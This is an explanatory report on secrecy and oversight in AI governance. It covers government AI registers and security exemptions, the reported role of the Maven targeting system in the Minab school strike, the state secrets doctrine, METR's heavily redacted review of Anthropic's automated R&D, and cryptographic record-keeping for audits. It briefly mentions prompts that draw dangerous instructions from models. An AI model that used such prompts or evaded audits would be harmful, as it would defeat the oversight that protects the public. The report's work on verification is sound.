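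The UK government's guidance allows departments to withhold details from these records if publishing them could endanger safety, hamper the police, harm a company's commercial interests or help people game the system. When asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). They are not a full register, because a tool that only helps officials with internal work needs no record. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service studied whether the records improve public understanding and trust. An audit of whether they are complete would be more useful, because readers are worse off trusting an incomplete list than knowing its limits.

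### What the security exemptions leave out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies, and a system loses it if a police force borrows the system for ordinary law enforcement. The Act still covers general-purpose models on the open market, but nobody has to tell the Commission's AI Office how an army uses them. The Act does not define national security, so a government can avoid registering or assessing a surveillance tool by classifying it as a national security system, at least until a court rules otherwise.

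The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence, and countries that join need not apply it to national security work, though that work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. This condition is worth having, but countries don't have to report on it, so outsiders have little chance of finding out whether an intelligence service meets it.

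American guidance exempts whole organisations rather than particular uses of AI. OMB's rules exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, so the Pentagon need not list software that schedules truck repairs or software that selects targets. This exemption is broader than secrecy requires. A framework published under President Biden in October 2024 required national security agencies to list their high-impact AI uses every year for the President's national security adviser, though not for the public, so it is evidently possible to compile such lists.

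### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, sensor data and intelligence reports, and suggests targets. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

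On that first day, February 28, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target (Just Security). The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The targeting platform also carried warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three people told CNN that officers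 had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Maven's role became public in October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that the mislabelled site was among those Maven recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which runs the war, had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

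Almost none of this came from a Pentagon publication. The New York Times (2026) got the inquiry's preliminary finding from unnamed officials. The government itself disclosed one use of AI, but only to help Elon Musk in a lawsuit over a data centre. It told the court that the military had used Musk's model Grok for strikes on Iran, to show that his AI mattered to national security (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

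| When the public learned it (2026) | What it learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 11 days after the strike | American forces had probably hit the school by mistake | Unnamed officials |
| June, over three months after | The military had used Grok in the war | A government court filing |
| July, over four months after | Officers had ignored warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed sources |
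| October, over seven months after | Maven had recommended the site | People involved in the internal review |
| Still unpublished on November 26 | The Pentagon's own findings | |

Members of Congress had little more success than the public in getting answers. Within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether Maven had picked out the school (Air Force Times). The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent. They publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked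 for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections.

The Pentagon has published investigation reports faster in the past. In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and less than seven months later Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. When the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, the Navy's report was public by late August. The report omitted that the ship had been in Iranian waters, but it gave journalists an official account to test, and they established the ship's location four years later.

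### How the Pentagon and the companies have answered

The Pentagon has said very little. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an interviewer, "We're still investigating, and that's where I'll leave it today," and added that the United States never targets civilians. His office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that something had struck the school site (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The military was more willing to discuss AI's benefits. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

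Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Several unnamed officials have said the same, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed people and old data. They may well be right about where the error started, but Bloomberg's account suggests that the software passed it on to a list of targets so quickly that people had little time to notice. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up such mistakes. He thinks the most important thing is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

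Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, has said it doesn't know what happened. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he could not say what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

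If Amodei is right, requiring Anthropic to disclose information could not have filled this gap, because the company did not have the information. Only the military can say what Maven displayed to the people who approved the strike, whether they saw the warnings, how long they looked, and how many other targets had equally old labels.

### The case for the exemptions

Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew which images confuse Maven could disguise a missile launcher to match them. Spies can combine individually harmless pieces of information into something useful, so even a list of system names carries some risk. Witnesses in an inquiry may speak more frankly if they expect their testimony to stay private. Openness would also be one-sided, since Iran will not publish its own targeting errors. The EU also had a legal reason, since its treaties leave national security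 to the member states.

These reasons justify keeping particular facts secret, but the exemptions cover whole institutions or purposes. Iran already knows that missiles hit the school, and has the wreckage. Telling Americans that an old database entry was to blame hardly helps Iran in the next battle. The number of people who use Maven is no great secret either, since the Pentagon announced plans for thousands of users when it bought the software.

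The US Air Force has a workable answer to the more serious worry, that openness would make witnesses less frank. After a crash, it usually runs two investigations. Witnesses in the safety investigation can speak in confidence, and the Air Force uses what they say to prevent another accident. A second board collects its own evidence and writes a public report.

A government's duty to its own citizens does not depend on what Iran does, though inspections between rival states would be unacceptable if only one side had to submit to them. Whether a government should disclose a given fact depends on whether it would help an enemy fight, the same test that limits openness in arms control. The EU has no power over national security, so each national parliament is free to write the missing rules.

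Legislators, inspectors and courts need to receive a record by a fixed date that the Pentagon cannot postpone. Defenders of the exemptions can also argue that armies already answer to these overseers, but in the Minab case, legislators asked for findings and got none for nearly nine months. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of any lawsuit that relatives of the dead brought in the United States.

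### Graded disclosure for military systems

A legislature could replace a blanket exemption with graded disclosure, under which more sensitive material goes to fewer people. For a targeting system like Maven, the grades might look like this.

| Grade | Contents | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Users, strikes supported, share of suggestions that staff rejected | The public | Yearly |
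| Policies | Who must approve a strike, and when someone must recheck old intelligence | The public, without exact thresholds | When they take effect |
| Test results | Error rates on sites whose real use is known | The public for a summary; legislative committees for the details | Before first use and after major changes |
| Incident reports | The site, the deaths, the causes and the remedy | The public, with redactions | First notice within days, findings by a set deadline |
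| Full files | Logs, images, database entries and names | Reviewers with security clearance | On request |

Some of this exists already. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and its operational testing office publishes yearly summaries of how major weapons perform, even when the findings are unflattering.

The public could learn little from counts of approvals and rejections alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff rejected 10 of 1,000 suggestions from Maven. The software might have been very accurate, or the staff might have barely checked its suggestions. If reviewers with security clearances then checked 100 of the approved suggestions at random and found outdated labels on four, about 40 of the 990 approved suggestions would probably have outdated labels, and the staff would have missed most of the errors. The reviewers could publish that conclusion without naming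 any sites.

Incident reports need a trigger that the military doesn't control. Hudson's article proposes that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. Any government would find it hard to pause all use of Maven in the middle of a war, and the rule would give an enemy a reason to stage or exaggerate an incident. A narrower rule might work better. After a strike like the one on Minab, the military could stop using only the targets with labels of the same age until someone had rechecked them.

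The full files matter because all the other grades depend on them. An army could undercount its errors or describe a test too favorably, and the public would have no way to tell. A reviewer who can compare the published figures with Maven's logs could catch this if the army cannot edit the logs first and the reviewer may say publicly that the figures are wrong.

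## Judging claims that something must stay secret

Armies, agencies and companies sometimes refuse to hand over a record, saying that disclosing it would do harm. They may call the information a trade secret, a security risk or a state secret. Outsiders find such secrecy claims hard to judge because most of the evidence for or against them is in the record itself.

### Three grounds for secrecy

A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A developer's method of training a model can easily qualify, since a rival who learned it might save months of experiments. But Theranos, an American blood-testing company, also cited trade secrets when people asked how its machines worked. In 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that the company ran most of its tests on other firms' equipment.

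Some information should stay secret for a time because it would help attackers. For example, a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous to publish until the developer has blocked it. But companies can also use this argument to avoid embarrassment. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop three computer scientists from publishing a weakness in a chip that keeps thieves from starting a car. The scientists had warned the chip's maker months earlier. They published in 2015, after removing one sentence. Volkswagen had reason to worry, because it could not easily replace the chips in cars already on the road. But if the court had asked which passage was dangerous, it might have reached the same result two years sooner.

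State secrets are facts whose release would damage a country's defence or foreign relations, such as the name of a spy or the range of a radar. Governments have also claimed state secrets to cover up clerical mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. The government fought Ibrahim's lawsuit for eight years, partly by claiming state secrets, until a judge described the mistake in a 2014 ruling.

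An organisation may have several grounds for secrecy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A security engineer should judge the first claim, which usually stops applying once the company fixes the weakness that the information would reveal. The second depends on what rivals already know, and stops applying when they catch up. If a party cites several grounds for a whole document, as the White House did for its testing framework, outsiders cannot tell which ground applies to which page.

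### United States v. Reynolds

In October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers who were among the dead sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. According to the appeals court's 1951 decision, *Reynolds v. United States*, the Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

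The trial judge ordered the government to show the report to the court alone, so that the judge could decide whether the claim was sound. The government refused, and the judge ruled for the widows. The appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision six to three in March 1953.

In *United States v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Vinson (1953) set out a procedure that American courts still use. The head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances show such a danger, the court should not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". The Court reasoned that air power depended on new electronic devices and that the crashed plane had been testing some, so the accident report might describe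 them. It also noted that the government had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers came across it in 2000. It described an engine fire, crew mistakes, and the absence of heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for its B-29s to prevent such fires. It revealed almost nothing about the electronic equipment. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Supreme Court Creates “State Secrets” Doctrine* notes that the report might have vindicated the families.

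The families asked the courts to reopen the case, and in *Herring v. United States* (2005) a federal appeals court refused. To undo such an old judgment, they had to prove that government officials had deliberately deceived the court. The judges concluded that the Air Force's sworn statement could be read as true. It could have meant that the workings of the B-29, including its faults, were secret because the plane was still in service. The court had to decide only whether the claim was a fraud, not whether the secrecy had been justified. Because the Air Force had never specified which secrets the report contained, the families could not prove the claim false half a century later.

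The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher thinks the Supreme Court would have done better to rule for the widows or read the report in private, according to *In the Name of National Security*, FAS's notice of his book on the case. In a later article, Fisher quotes a question from an old treatise on evidence: why may every subordinate in a department know a secret when the presiding judge may not? It's a good question, though a private reading might not have changed the result, because the country was at war in Korea and a judge in 1953 might well have agreed that the faults of a bomber were sensitive. But the judge could at least have told the widows that the report contained nothing about secret electronics. *Reynolds* doesn't forbid judges to read such files, and in later cases many have.

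### How much officials classify without need

Nobody has measured overclassification directly, because that would require independently reviewing an enormous number of documents. American agencies reported roughly 50 million classification decisions in the 2017 fiscal year, most of which copied an existing secrecy marking into a new document or email.

Officials who have handled classified material give widely different estimates of how much of it is classified unnecessarily. Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he read for the inquiry. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought only about a tenth of classification protected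 real secrets. These are impressions, and each person saw different files, but none of the three had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel provides firmer evidence. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses and then rejects an appeal, the requester can go to the panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives and other agencies. Between 1996 and the mid-2010s, the panel at least partly overruled the agency on roughly seven in ten of the documents it decided, releasing them in full or in part.

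This doesn't mean seven in ten secrets are unjustified, because people appeal when they expect to win, many of the documents are decades old, and a partial release may add only a sentence. The panel is also slow, and its backlog has exceeded a thousand appeals. The 2009 executive order governing this process excludes documents at issue in a pending lawsuit, so Protect Democracy probably could not use the process to get the White House testing framework while suing for the same records.

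The same order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or errors, or to prevent embarrassment. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because most of the people who could report a violation either committed it or work for someone who did.

### Business secrets in government files

Companies give governments a lot of information, and since 2019 American agencies have been able to keep it from the public more easily. In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in from food stamps. The department refused. After a trial, a judge ordered it to release the figures, finding that they might help competitors somewhat but would not substantially harm the shops. The department accepted the ruling, but the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, appealed in its place.

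The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information. Since 1974, courts had generally allowed this only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a six-justice majority found that the act's text does not require substantial harm. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

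Under the ruling, an AI developer that shares test results with CAISI under a promise of confidentiality has a strong argument for keeping them from people who request them, even if a competitor would learn nothing useful from them. A company can therefore protect a bad result in the same way as a valuable method. The best argument for the rule is that companies will share more if they trust the government to keep the information confidential, which matters a lot where testing is voluntary.

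The newspaper's request predated the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm. At least one federal trial court has since read that rule as restoring part of what *Argus Leader* removed. Legislators could act before the courts settle this by listing in an AI law the facts that a developer may never claim as confidential, such as the date of a government test and whether the model passed.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

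The companies' evaluators face similar questions, but no statute settles them. For its November 2026 assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, METR had agreed that the company could redact any non-public information, so most of the key evidence is missing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment.

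Readers could still learn quite a lot. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It published a statistical estimate that progress on an index combining many benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who trusted only the published numbers could therefore conclude that progress had sped up, but not by how much.

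The hidden evidence mattered more for the cause of the acceleration and for what might happen next. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The evidence it saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the loss of the bottleneck analysis and took METR to be implying that the full evidence made a stronger case than the public part. That inference calls for caution, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous.

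METR could say more about the redactions than about the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's complaint that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

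METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It is hard to see how admitting that uncertainty in August would have helped a rival build a better model. METR had not always looked at such choices. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the company's February report, did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out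 non-public evidence.

Anthropic said it redacted details because they could speed up other developers. That reason is both commercial and safety-related. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing the details could harm everyone. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4 White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a case against publication does not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee, and asked for a private copy by December 11. Byrne is right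 to distinguish the two. Anthropic could still object that politicians leak and that other legislatures would want the same access, but it would have to explain why no secure arrangement would work. American legislators have a stronger tool, the subpoena, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress use it on the company.

### A procedure for reviewing a claim

These cases suggest six steps, in this order. They can apply to an agency's claim as well as to a company's.

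1. **A specific claim.** The holder marks each passage it wants to withhold and gives the ground for it. The Air Force would have had to separate any pages about electronics from those about heat shields.
2. **A named harm.** The holder explains who could do what with the passage that they cannot do now. "A rival could copy this training method" is an answer that an expert can test, while "this is commercially sensitive" is not. Losing a lawsuit or an election does not count as a harm.
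3. **An expiry date.** Secrecy ends on a fixed date or after an event, such as the repair of a flaw, unless the holder makes the case again. The 2009 classification order sets a default of ten years when an official cannot name an earlier date, which is far too long for most facts about AI models.
4. **An independent reader with access.** Someone outside the organisation reads the whole file, including the parts around each redaction, and can order the release of passages that fail the first three steps.
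5. **A public summary.** The reader publishes the main conclusions, how far they depend on hidden material, and whether the redactions seem justified. The holder may correct errors and point out secrets but may not veto the verdict.
6. **A log of what was withheld.** Each entry gives the length of the passage, the ground, the harm, the expiry date and the official who approved it, along with a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

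*Reynolds* and the Anthropic assessment compare as follows.

| Step | The Air Force's claim | Anthropic's redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | The whole accident report | Particular evidence, described by type |
| Named harm | Danger to security, flying safety and secret equipment | Other developers could speed up |
| Expiry date | None | None in the letter to Parliament |
| Independent reader | None | METR, without power to overrule |
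| Public summary | None | Conclusions, ranges and warnings about redactions |
| Log | None | METR's table of evidence |

Anthropic's arrangement is much better than the Air Force's, and the company agreed to it voluntarily. But it lacks a date and gives METR no power to overrule.

The full procedure would be slow if a reader had to rule on every line. In a file with 500 redactions, for example, the reader could instead examine all those that affect the conclusions and a random 50 of the rest. If many of the 50 were unjustified, the holder would have to redo the whole set. The few log entries that would themselves reveal a secret, such as the existence of an undercover operation, should go only to the reader.

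### Who should read the file

The fourth step is the hardest to get right. Judges, special advocates and cleared reviewers can all read secret files, but each has its own weakness.

An independent judge can read a file in private and order its release. But the judge usually hears from only one side, may know little about the subject, and will hesitate to overrule a general or a security engineer who warns that release would be disastrous. The judge also depends on whoever holds the records to hand over all of them. In 2011 a federal judge in California ruled that the FBI had misled the court about which records it held on several Muslim groups. The deception came out only because the judge had demanded the full files.

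Britain tries to represent people who cannot see secret evidence by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the evidence and argue for the person it concerns. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to other civil cases in 2013. Once the advocates have read the evidence, however, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. If a government claimed that a secret test showed a company's model could help design a nerve agent, the advocate might suspect that the testers had used an altered version of the model, but could not ask the company's engineers without permission. In 2011 most special advocates told the government that such proceedings were inherently unfair. British courts have reduced the problem in some cases about personal liberty by requiring the government to disclose at least the gist of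 its evidence.

Cleared reviewers, such as inspectors general or METR's staff, can bring more expertise, stay for weeks, and keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. But fewer colleagues can then check their reasoning.

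A more serious weakness is that these reviewers may need the holder's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the AI agents that four companies use internally, is unusually frank about this. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without anyone being told. METR challenged redactions only when the matter seemed important enough, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, it kept control over publication, which earlier agreements had not always allowed. Government reviewers in the United States have a similar problem, because the executive branch both holds the secrets and grants the security clearances.

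*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make deep access safer for companies. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. These measures would help prevent leaks, but a regulator that received the full report could suppress it.

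A combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. A cleared reviewer could read everything and list the redactions that seem unjustified. A special advocate could argue for releasing those passages, and could send written questions to outside experts after a court officer had checked the wording for secrets. A judge would then decide, with a deadline of weeks because a model may be obsolete within months. In the meantime, the reviewer should be free to publish a summary of the undisputed findings.

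## Keeping records that outsiders can check without reading them

A cleared reviewer who opens an agency's file a year after a test needs to know that nobody has rewritten it since. The public needs the same assurance but cannot see the file. Cryptography can help both, and the simplest tools are cheap enough for a small testing agency to use today.

### Fixing a document without publishing it

A hash function is a public calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The most common one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its fingerprint.

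An agency can therefore publish a report's fingerprint today and the report itself in three years, and readers can check that it is the same report. Cryptographers call the published fingerprint a commitment. But if the report contained only the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. To prevent this, the agency should add a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and reveal the number along with the report. Losing the number has to count as losing the report, because otherwise the agency could avoid the check by claiming to have lost the number.

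Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1. An agency that keeps secrets for decades would have to commit to its old files again under a newer function before the old one failed.

### A log that exposes deletions

The agency should post its commitment to an append-only log, a public list that people can add to but not edit, so that it can't quietly withdraw the commitment later. In a simple version, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 41. The agency could recalculate every later entry to hide the change, but the newest fingerprint, a single line of text, would then differ from the one that outsiders had saved. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing its log's latest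 fingerprint in the classified pages of *The New York Times*.

Larger logs combine the fingerprints in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. With this structure, known as a Merkle tree, the log's keeper can prove that an entry is among a million others by supplying about 20 fingerprints. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose forged website certificates.

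A dishonest keeper could still show one log to journalists and a different one to the auditor, and each log would look consistent on its own. The journalists and the auditor would discover this only by comparing the newest fingerprints of their logs. Several bodies outside the agency should therefore save these fingerprints and exchange them regularly.

### One agency's records, from test to audit

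Suppose a testing agency finds that a model gave usable instructions for a cyberattack in 6 of 50 attempts, and finishes its report, number 412, on March 3. The same day, the agency posts an entry with the report's number, date, type, commitment and expected publication date. On March 20 the head of the agency decides to take no action. That decision becomes entry 413. The public can see that the agency wrote a report and then made a decision, but not which model they concerned.

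In September criminals use the model in a serious attack, and officials have a motive to alter the file to make themselves look better. A year later an auditor with security clearance collects the files and random numbers, recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the log.

| What officials did | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changed "6 of 50" to "0 of 50" in September | The fingerprint does not match entry 412 |
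| Destroyed the report | Entry 412 has no file |
| Destroyed the report and removed the entry | The log conflicts with copies that outsiders saved |
| Wrote a memo in September and dated it March | The file has no entry from March |
| Wrote "0 of 50" in the original report | Everything matches |
| Never wrote a report | There is nothing to compare |

As the last two rows show, a commitment can prove that a record has not changed since the agency committed to it, but not that the record was true or complete at that time.

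### How many files the auditor must read

A computer can compare every fingerprint in seconds. Checking whether a report was true in the first place takes much longer, because the auditor has to compare it with the raw test results and perhaps question staff. The auditor will usually have time to do this only for a sample of reports.

If 2 percent of the records are false, each randomly chosen record has a 98 percent chance of being true. The chance that all 150 records in a sample are true is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. That chance falls quickly as false records become rarer.

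| Share of records that are false | Chance that 150 random records include one | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a very large archive and an auditor who recognises every false record on reading it. If the auditor recognised only half of them, the chance at a 2 percent rate of false records would drop to 78 percent, the same as a perfect auditor's chance at a 1 percent rate.

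Random sampling is good at detecting repeated falsification but can easily miss a single falsified record. If an agency has 1,000 records and has falsified only the most important one, a random sample of 150 has a 15 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read all the most important records, such as decisions not to act after an alarming test, and sample the rest, as with a long list of redactions.

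This arithmetic fails if the agency chooses the sample. An agency that picks all 150 records will pick true ones, and the chance of detection is zero. If it picks half, the auditor has only 75 random records, and the chance is 78 percent. Letting the agency withhold a few files as too sensitive can be just as bad. If 2 percent of the records are false, an agency that may withhold 2 percent can withhold exactly those. As with New START's missile lists, the agency has to commit to all its records before the auditor draws the sample. The draw should preferably use dice or a public lottery so that neither side can influence it.

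### Proving a fact about a secret

Sometimes even a cleared auditor is not allowed to see the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper.

Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

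Alice could cheat by making one pair unequal, so that it cancels out the difference between her bags. That works only if Bob leaves her that pair, which is a one-in-ten chance. If they run the procedure three times, her chance of cheating undetected falls to one in a thousand.

The same three researchers developed the method for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads but could not tell whether an object under a cover was a real warhead. Firing neutrons through the object would show whether it was real, but the resulting image would also reveal the design.

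Their solution ensures that nobody ever records the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector unobstructed, and that a real warhead lets 600 of them through. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of 400. When a real warhead is in the beam, the total is 1,000 at that detector and at every other. An inspector who sees the same number everywhere learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 700 neutrons through gives a total of 1,100, so the inspector can detect it.

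The host could preload the detectors to suit the fake instead. To guard against this, the inspector brings in a second warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one from a deployed missile, and decides at random which preloaded set goes with which object. A host with one fake then has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

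*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory test of this, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The detectors formed visible bubbles when neutrons hit them and had no electronics that either side could tamper with. An identical arrangement of cubes gave a flat result, as expected. Three of the four altered arrangements were clearly detected. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline and needed more testing.

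They also calculated the chance that a large-scale cheat would succeed. Suppose nine of ten objects are fake and a test misses a mismatch one time in ten. The host's best plan is to prepare nine preloads for the fakes and one for the genuine warhead. There is a 10 percent chance that the inspector pairs them all as the host hoped, and a further 9 percent chance that the pairing is wrong but the test misses it. The host therefore escapes detection 19 percent of the time, and further rounds reduce this chance.

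Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found practical problems, which they describe in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. A run of perfect matches proves only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. The method therefore depends on the reference warhead being genuine, and inspectors would have to keep track of it for years. Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. A failed test also reveals part of the preload, so a slightly misaligned object could leak an honest host's secrets.

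Classic zero-knowledge proofs raise another difficulty that matters more for public oversight. Alice's proof convinces Bob because he made the random choices himself. He can't use it to convince anyone else, because he and Alice could have agreed on those choices beforehand. Governments that disarm want to convince other countries as well as each other. Public oversight likewise needs proofs that anyone can check later.

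### The ledger for sealed surveillance orders

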